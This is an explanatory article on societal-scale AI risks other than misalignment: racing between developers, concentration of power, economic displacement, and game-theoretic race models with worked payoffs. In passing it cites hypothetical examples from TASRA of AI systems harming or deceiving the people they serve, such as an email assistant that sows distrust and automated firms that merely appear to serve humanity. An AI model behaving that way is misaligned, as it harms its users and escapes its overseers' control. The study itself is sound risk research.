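# Catastrophic AI risks beyond misalignment: failed coordination, economic transition and concentrated power

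## What can still go wrong when AI does what its operators want

Catastrophic risks beyond misalignment are ways that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting harm to whole societies even though each AI system does what its operators want. Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its operators did not intend, has received most of the attention. Critch and Russell (2023) noted in *TASRA*, their classification of society-wide risks from AI, that most research papers on such risks had looked at a single misaligned system. Other dangers come from the people and institutions around these systems. Companies or states may race one another past safe limits, workers may lose the income that gave them bargaining power, and a few people may gain control that nobody else can check.

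### Two meanings of "alignment"

Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. Paul Christiano, a researcher who did much to spread the term, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a matter of whether an AI is "trying to do what you want", and added that there are other ways for AI to go poorly. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) separates intent alignment from competence, because a system can try to do what its operator wants and still misread a request or overlook a side effect.

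Value alignment is a more ambitious goal, in which a system acts on human values or in the interest of everyone its actions affect. Christiano has also used "alignment" by itself in roughly this broader sense. *AI alignment topics*, his note on research funding, defines it as building systems that "robustly advance human interests".

Suppose a landlord asks an AI system for the cheapest lawful way to get all the tenants out of a building. An intent-aligned system works out a plan. A value-aligned system also considers what happens to the tenants, and might propose something else or decline. The two systems may behave identically when the operator is considerate, which is one reason people switch between the two meanings of "aligned" without noticing.

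### Assuming the problem solved

*Alignment is not all you need*, a forum post by a staff member of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, identifies three sources of catastrophic risk that would remain if researchers solved intent alignment: coordination, the distribution of power, and the economic transition. The author is considering AI that can do what most remote workers do, at human level in almost every economically relevant field and far above it in many.

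AI can already do some AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the company's own measurement of how much its coding agents speed up its research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the November figures: agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in September the company's chief scientist had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules.

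The BlueDot author first describes a coordination failure, in which each party follows its own incentives and everyone ends up worse off than if they had acted together. Whoever reaches advanced AI first stands to gain a great deal, so every developer has a reason to rush, and a careful developer that slows down may only let a careless one take the lead. Developers could therefore leave a working alignment method unused.

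Even if developers everywhere coordinated to release only intent-aligned systems, the distribution of power would still be a problem, because whoever controls machines that can research, invent and work better than people controls most of what an economy can produce. Industrial machinery amplified human labour, so its owners still needed workers, but advanced AI might replace workers altogether. The author expects the first holder of such systems to be able to dominate others by military, economic or political means, and doubts that any regulator could enforce rules against an opponent with overwhelmingly better technology. A small group might even seize a state, using AI in place of human supporters. Giving everyone access is not an easy solution, because it depends on the goodwill of whoever has the systems first. Openly releasing the trained models would also favour whoever owns the most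 computing hardware.

Finally, even if the leading developer chooses not to dominate anyone, people will still need some claim on what the economy produces once machines do all the jobs. The usual suggestion is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. The author worries that even if the money exists, a government may have little reason to keep paying people who offer nothing it needs in return. Countries that are home to AI companies may also have little reason to support the populations of other countries, including rivals.

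Each step of the argument assumes more success at alignment than the last, which makes the argument stronger than a plain list of worries. But this also changes what "assume alignment solved" means. For coordination, it means only that a working alignment method exists, while for power and the economy it means that every system in use is aligned.

People could use capable AI to work on these problems. The author replies that early systems may not be good enough, and that by the time they are, the problems will have arrived. This overlooks that AI improves gradually, and a system that cannot yet run an economy might still help negotiate a treaty. Critch and Russell suggest research on AI mediators that would help two parties find terms both can accept. They also call reducing war this way a long shot, and a mediator helps only parties who want an agreement.

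### How bad is catastrophic?

Plenty of harm from AI falls short of catastrophe. Two properties mark the threshold: scale and irreversibility.

Critch and Russell distinguish harm to individual people from harm to a whole society, and count individual harms as "societal-scale" once they are widespread enough. Scale alone is too weak a standard for catastrophe, because even very large harms can sometimes be reversed quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share-trading programs from many companies interacted so badly that they wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, but people soon stepped in and reversed the damage. In the funding note, Christiano likewise distinguishes irreversible effects on society's course from short-term problems.

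*TASRA* tells a fictional story of how a society might cross the threshold without noticing. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do their jobs. Firms that keep people fall behind on price and speed, until nearly all firms have automated fully or closed. A group of automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight begins to trade mostly within the group, forming what Critch and Russell call a production web, which needs no outside input. Board members can no longer tell whether these firms serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it from using up farmland and drinking water.

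Almost everyone in the story loses their job early on, but life improves for a while, with cheap goods and severance pay that is sometimes enough to retire on. The catastrophe comes later, when people lose any means to change course, an example of what other writers call gradual disempowerment. Critch and Russell offer the story only as an illustration, and it isn't evidence that this will happen, but it helps distinguish catastrophe from ordinary unemployment and inequality. A deep recession can ruin millions of lives and still leave voters, unions and courts able to repair some of the damage. Mass unemployment or extreme inequality becomes catastrophic, in the sense used here, when the people who lose out also lose the power to do anything about it.

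### Harm without a culprit

The three-part division has precedents. In 2019, analysts commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, the bad user or the faulty machine. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that people make decisions in. They compare this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

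Zwetsloot and Dafoe use railways as their historical example. According to one prominent account of the First World War, Europe's interlocking train timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute this. If the account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a comparable effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Better data analysis could reveal where a state hides its missiles and submarines. If that state feared losing them, it might escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count labour displacement and monopoly as structural risks, so their category already covers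 much of the BlueDot list.

To classify the risks without gaps, Critch and Russell built a decision tree like those safety engineers use to trace every way a plant could fail. The tree sorts risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

| Type of risk | How the harm arises | Example in *TASRA* |
|---|---|---|
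| Diffusion of responsibility | No single institution is mainly responsible for the technology | The production web |
| Bigger than expected | A system reaches much further than its makers foresaw | A popular advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to quit jobs or college |
| Worse than expected | A system meant to have a large, good effect has a bad one | An email assistant learns to make its users distrust each other |
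| Wilful indifference | The makers carry on with a harmful product because it pays | A company's automated testing wins users by creating problems among them |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals turn a system to harmful ends | Delivery drones carry explosives |
| State weaponisation | States use AI in war | Armed drones kill on a mass scale |

In Critch and Russell's tree, coordination failures mostly fit under diffusion of responsibility, which also covers the economic transition through the production web scenario. Power concentration, a shift of control to so few people that others can no longer check them, has no category of its own. A government that turned armed drones on its opponents would come under state weaponisation, but a company that lawfully bought up most of an economy would be hard to place. The tree is better for identifying who is accountable, and the BlueDot author's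 shorter list for identifying what people could lose.

Critch and Russell also explain why intent alignment cannot settle these matters. Intent alignment concerns what they call single/single delegation, in which one person hands tasks to one system. In a real society, many people delegate to many systems at once, and systems that each serve their own user faithfully can undo one another's work.

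### A safeguard that nobody switched on

The boundary between misalignment and the other risks is unclear when a developer has a working alignment method but releases a system without using it. The developer may skip the method because it takes time and a rival is close behind. Christiano calls what developers give up by insisting on aligned systems the "alignment tax". In this case, the released system pursues goals that nobody intended, with disastrous results.

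This is both a misalignment disaster and a coordination failure. Something similar happened on a small scale in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had turned off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

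Better vision software would not have saved the victim, whereas a rule requiring every company to leave the brake on might have. Similarly, more alignment research helps with the developer in a hurry only if it makes the method take less time or money to use, while liability law, regulation or an agreement with the rival changes the developer's incentives. The categories differ in what would fix the problem, and one event can belong to two of them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, similarly treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular danger.

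Calling a risk "structural" can understate people's responsibility for it. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post preferred the law's graded scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accident. On that scale, a developer that knowingly skips a safeguard would count as reckless, however strong the competition.

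One commenter on the BlueDot post thinks no developer would skip an alignment method it had paid to find, because a developer that fails to align its system dies along with everyone else. That argument is persuasive for a developer that fully believes in the danger, but much less so for one that thinks the risk is small or expects a rival to skip the method anyway.

### Would AI with human values solve all three?

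The same commenter raised a more basic objection, that people don't need to keep control of the economy if AI is aligned with human values, because the AI will run it for their benefit. Such an AI also wouldn't help its owner dominate others. The BlueDot author answered that the post was about intent alignment, and that a system serving its creators' interests could work well for them but badly for the world. The commenter then conceded having used "alignment" in two senses, and agreed that with intent alignment, the winners of the race would control the economy through their machines. The economic problem would then become one of who holds power. Another reader still held that teaching AI systems human values would solve many of these problems, which seems right but incomplete.

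Much therefore depends on what developers are trying to build. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the document that sets out how its models should behave, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command that consists of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. They should still refuse some instructions, because hard rules forbid helping with catastrophic harm, among other things. Developers and users can't override these rules, but OpenAI writes them.

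OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to understand human values well enough to use judgment where instructions run out, which is a step towards value alignment. But the company still describes faithfulness to human intent as "the foundation of this approach", in a statement carried in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new text also warns against a model that privately decides what future society should choose. Not every developer puts this much emphasis on human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic, a rival company, wrote for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue.

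Even a developer that trained its AI to follow human values would solve only part of the problem. It could not stop a competitor from selling a more obedient system to customers who want one. It would also have to decide whose values to use, and that decision is a form of power. OpenAI gives much the same reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. Doing so, it says, would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

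## Why competing developers cut safety

Competition makes AI development more dangerous when being first brings a large reward, safety work takes time, and a disaster would harm everyone. A company that delays a release for six more months of tests bears the loss of its lead alone, but most of the people those tests protect are outside the company. Managers who worry about safety might therefore still release early, and their rivals can predict this, so they hurry too.

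### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two simple games that fit this situation. Developers A and B each either hold back, taking the time that safety needs, or race. Higher payoffs are better, and A's payoff comes first. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing while the other holds back brings the best payoff of all:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
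|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Developer A does better by racing whatever developer B does. If B holds back, racing gives A a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if B races, it gives A 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence, presents this game as the usual argument for racing, then rejects that argument.

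The trust dilemma swaps the two highest payoffs, so that each developer likes mutual restraint better than racing alone:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on what A expects from B. If B holds back with probability p, holding back brings A an average of 4p, while racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two developers who both want restraint can end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

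Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which winning alone is worse for a state than mutual restraint. In their view, a state has a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But AI that powerful would also give nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack before the project was finished. Losing control of it would be catastrophic, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

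This depends on what governments believe. A government that is confident it can control the system and fears a rival's victory will still prefer winning alone to any other outcome. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state may think its survival is more likely to be threatened by its adversary than by a danger facing all humanity. Their argument also applies less well to companies, which have little reason to fear a military strike from a competitor.

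### How far safety falls

In these games a developer is either careful or not, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose how careful to be. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

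A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more, relative to cutting corners, in deciding who wins.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε:

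- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because whoever wins succeeds with probability s, and its own success is worth e more than a rival's. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The team keeps cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

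s = μ/(ne)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, safety is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five, so the probability of disaster is 50% or 80%. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win anyway, so each has less to lose from taking risks, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. Halving enmity to 0.5 would restore full safety with two teams, but raise it only to 0.4 with five.

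### When rivals know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues expected some of these results, but they were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With μ and e still equal to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
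| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to cut corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners if the second-best team is close behind. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when capability matters more relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins (larger values of μ) and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe (maximum enmity). This is because the winner will be reckless under public knowledge if the top two teams are close, but under private knowledge only if every team is weak.

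In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that a race in which states know each other's capabilities is riskier than one in which each knows only its own, but only when small leads are nearly decisive. Otherwise it is safer on balance, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. A race in which no state knows any capability, even its own, is still at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

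In their historical examples, too, a race sped up both when a country learned of its rival's progress and when it was uncertain about it. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States saw how close its rival was and sped up its own programme. Uncertainty about Soviet long-range missiles had a similar effect. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it, but they do suggest that making AI companies disclose their progress could either calm a race or intensify it.

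How far a competitor is behind also affects whether it cuts safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states that can each deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind has little to gain from cutting safety. One that is closer and strongly hostile to the leader may take the gamble, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

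Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a game of at least five rounds. Choosing "Safe" moved a player one step forward, while choosing "Unsafe" moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The data supported neither the researchers' prediction that raising the maximum setback risk from 60% to 90% would make people more careful, nor their prediction that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

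Further analysis of 338 participants found that people chose the Unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the study is evidence about how people react to a rival, but not about whether they ignore harm to others.

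### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A developer may race because it wants the prize or because it doesn't count the danger it creates for others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated these motives in a model of a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during the period at the rate

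dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

K is a developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on capability research. Research productivity, φ(F), rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps with the work. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

The hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet:

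λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of using a system with capability F, and the term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by almost two-thirds. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan interprets the catastrophe as misalignment. It is also a coordination failure if developers could have avoided it by slowing down together.

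Developers who slow down know more about safety when they reach each capability level, but they also spend longer exposed to dangerous systems. In the baseline, the extra knowledge lowers risk more than the longer exposure raises it. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add risk.

A developer's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the discounted value of what it then owns:

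U = e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (B + Πp)

In this formula, H is the average of all the developers' cumulative hazards, T is the developer's own arrival date, and r is the monthly discount rate. B is the value the developer keeps whether or not it wins, Π is the prize, and p is its chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies the developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. In the baseline κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

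Gan then works out how much cumulative hazard one more month of delay must remove to be worth accepting. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone to maximise their joint payoff, the answer is r. Slowing down together costs the developers a month of discounting but doesn't change who wins. For each of N racing developers, the hurdle is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, set at one-half. With three developers, the parts are:

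| Source of pressure | Term | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Uncounted shared hazard | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |

The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The middle term arises because a catastrophe at one developer destroys all three developers' stakes, but the developer that causes it counts only its own third of the loss. Neither calculation includes harm to anyone else, so even the common rule is only what would be best for the developers.

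### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

With these hurdles and 5% of compute going to safety research, Gan gets the following results:

| Scenario | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
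| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The unlimited common rule cuts research to almost nothing. The period still ends after 69 months because compute keeps doubling, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research. If developers also used 25% of their compute for safety, a common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe to 4.1%.

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. That figure overstates the contest's importance because the two motives reinforce each other. If developers first counted all the hazard from their own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the original gap. Averaging the two results attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

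These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data on real companies. The 18-month period, the 75% probability and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the contest sensitivity that produces this behaviour. The 7.5% for the contest is therefore what the other two terms leave unexplained. The model shows only that if companies race this fast and the danger is this high, discounting and uncounted hazard are too weak to explain that speed. It does not show that companies will race this fast.

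In a lower-risk case, the probability of catastrophe is 25% under racing and 3.8% under a common rule. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the probability of catastrophe under racing is below about 11.8%, discounting and uncounted hazard are enough to push developers past the assumed speed even without a contest.

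Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, which would be in that range. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, however, so the right number for this model should be higher. The number affects which remedy looks most useful. Reducing the advantage of arriving first helps most if the danger is very high, while making developers pay for the danger they impose on others becomes more important at lower levels.

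*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies deciding when to deploy AI and finds that competition can make them rush even when they expect to lose money overall. In the model, the size of a catastrophe that everyone shares doesn't affect this decision. Private legal liability can discourage rushing because it adds a cost for the company that deploys an unsafe system.

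### More developers, more speed

In Gan's baseline, adding developers makes the race more dangerous. Two developers spend 11% of their compute on capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. With four or five, that share rises to the maximum of 95%, the takeoff period shrinks to 14.6 months, and the probability of catastrophe reaches 81%. This happens because each developer counts a smaller fraction of the shared hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from.

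This calculation assumes that, at a given pace, the industry's total hazard is the same however many developers there are. Gan also tried a version where each new developer adds its own hazard. In that version, developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their model divides a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms, whereas Gan's gives each new developer its own compute. As the number of firms grows, they move resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that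 a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it dropped out, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival in this model, but it can also improve safety when there are few firms. Limiting everyone's access to computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Having fewer developers isn't always safer, either. Armstrong and colleagues found that when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams make a weak and reckless winner less likely. Merging developers would also concentrate power, a danger none of these models measures.

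### Safety spending, open publication and slowing down alone

Developers who spend more on safety may also take more risks, which offsets part of the benefit. If Gan's three developers each raise their safety share from 5% to 25% while still racing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if they did not also increase capability research from 50% to 75%. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect between states, where making a technology somewhat safer can encourage riskier use and in some cases increase the total danger.

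Open publication has a much larger effect in Gan's model, at least in an ideal form. If all three developers immediately published all their findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, ending the contest. Each would also stop undercounting the danger its research adds. A developer building a separate system gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but counts only a third of that danger. When findings are shared, its research has a one-third effect on both the common arrival date and the common hazard, so it weighs the two as a common rule would. All three therefore slow to the coordinated pace.

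In practice, publication would fall short of this. Any delay gives the publisher a head start, companies can keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read what those companies release. The model also leaves out people who might misuse the published findings.

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% research share, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%. The reduction is about 27% of what a common rule would bring. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is large enough relative to what developers keep anyway. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up.

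In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three developers wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again. The developers in that model choose their pace once and cannot respond to what the others do later. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find conditions under which two firms that watch each other will hold back without a binding rule.

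## When rivals can slow down together

Developers that care only about their own profits may still slow down together, because a catastrophe would end those profits. Each needs some confidence that the others will too. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment and work out when watching each other is enough to hold both back.

### Keeping pace with safety

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A racing firm's capability therefore always grows faster than the threshold. Pacing means moving along with the threshold at speed g.

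There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, both face a risk of disaster that depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and that never falls as that gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay risky until safety catches up.

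Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Profits grow at rate α in the firm's own capability and fall at rate β in the rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β, but they face a hazard λ, which is constant in the simplest case. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but the hazard is zero. With a discount rate of r, the expected value of all future profits, per unit of today's profit, is

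racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If time is measured in years, g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, it is 0.02. Racing then adds two percentage points to annual profit growth, which isn't worth a hazard above 2% a year. When the hazard varies with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

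These numbers are only an example, and the cutoff rises with the profits at stake. If racing made the firms' profits grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, the cutoff would be 0.2, or about an 18% chance of disaster each year. Companies that expect AI to make them rich quickly would therefore pace only if they thought the danger was very large. The firms in the model also ignore harm to everyone else, and they would pace at lower levels of danger if they counted some of it.

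### Why both might race anyway

The inequality shows which outcome two level firms prefer, but it is not the full equilibrium condition. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. Both firms may prefer to pace and still end up in an equilibrium where both race.

Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, on the threshold, and its rival races whatever happens. If the leader paces for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α from its own capability. When both firms pace, each gets (1 − g)β of that back because its rival is also advancing more slowly. A rival that keeps racing gives nothing back, so slowing down pays only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, that is 0.05, and there are three regions:

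| Effective hazard per year | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Yes | No |
| From 0.02 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.05 | No | Yes |

Below 0.02, either firm could do better by abandoning joint pacing and racing, however its rival responded. Above 0.05, the danger is great enough that a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two cutoffs, what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other, as in a trust dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's example from this middle region, a small leader paces until its rival catches up, then goes back to racing. Against a rival that always races, this earns it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start.

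Whether the firms pause also depends on where they start. In the pacing equilibrium, two evenly matched firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because waiting would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. Firms that delay pacing too long may therefore lose their reason to do it.

A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may slow down immediately, race a little longer first, or never slow down. A leader that slows down therefore gives up its lead, which is a lot to ask of a company or country that sees its lead as protection.

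Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

### Spotting a rival that speeds up

Firms can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other stops. The threat works only if each firm can see when the other stops pacing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm's profits, the hazard and what its rival can see all depend on what the firm has deployed.

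During the lag, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival may start racing when it finds out, but it cannot undo the lead. In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 4.8 years when the hazard is 0.03 and about five months when it is 0.021, just above the lower cutoff.

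At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold with any lag, and below the lower cutoff it can't hold even with a short one. Even when pacing can hold, a short lag doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium in this version of the model.

The older finding by Armstrong and colleagues that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities seems to contradict this, but it concerns a different kind of information. In their model, teams learn how close the competition is, choose a safety level once, and cannot respond to what others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn that a rival has changed its behaviour while they still have time to respond.

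Real inspections would probably supply both kinds of information, because an inspector who confirms that a company has kept to an agreed pace will also learn roughly how advanced its systems are. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to race while a rival is years from success, because the leader can see that it has time for safety work. But near the end, a developer that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. It would be safer for inspectors to report whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace and reveal as little as possible about how close it is to succeeding.

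### When a shared disaster doesn't deter anyone

The same paper reaches a much gloomier conclusion than Fudenberg and Koh about restraint in general. Suppose two developers could each deploy an AI system worth 50, at a cost of 10. The system has an 80% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each developer 200, whoever caused it, and whoever deploys first takes the whole market. The expected payoffs are

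deploying first: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10

letting the rival deploy: −0.2 × 200 = −40

Deploying first loses money on average, but less than letting the rival do it. The expected loss from catastrophe, 40, is in both lines, so it doesn't affect the decision, and wouldn't even if the catastrophe were ten times as costly. The developer deploys as soon as the system is worth more than 12.5. If it counted its own expected loss from catastrophe, it would wait until the system was worth 62.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A costlier catastrophe widens this range because it raises only the upper value.

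The hazard cancels out in *Strategic Preemption* because a developer can only deploy or watch its rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. There is no option in which both wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the danger for both firms, at least until its rival catches up, so the hazard still affects its decision. *Strategic Preemption* gives the same kind of explanation for its disagreement with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their model covers the decision to enter a race, whereas *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the race is under way and the rival is accelerating.

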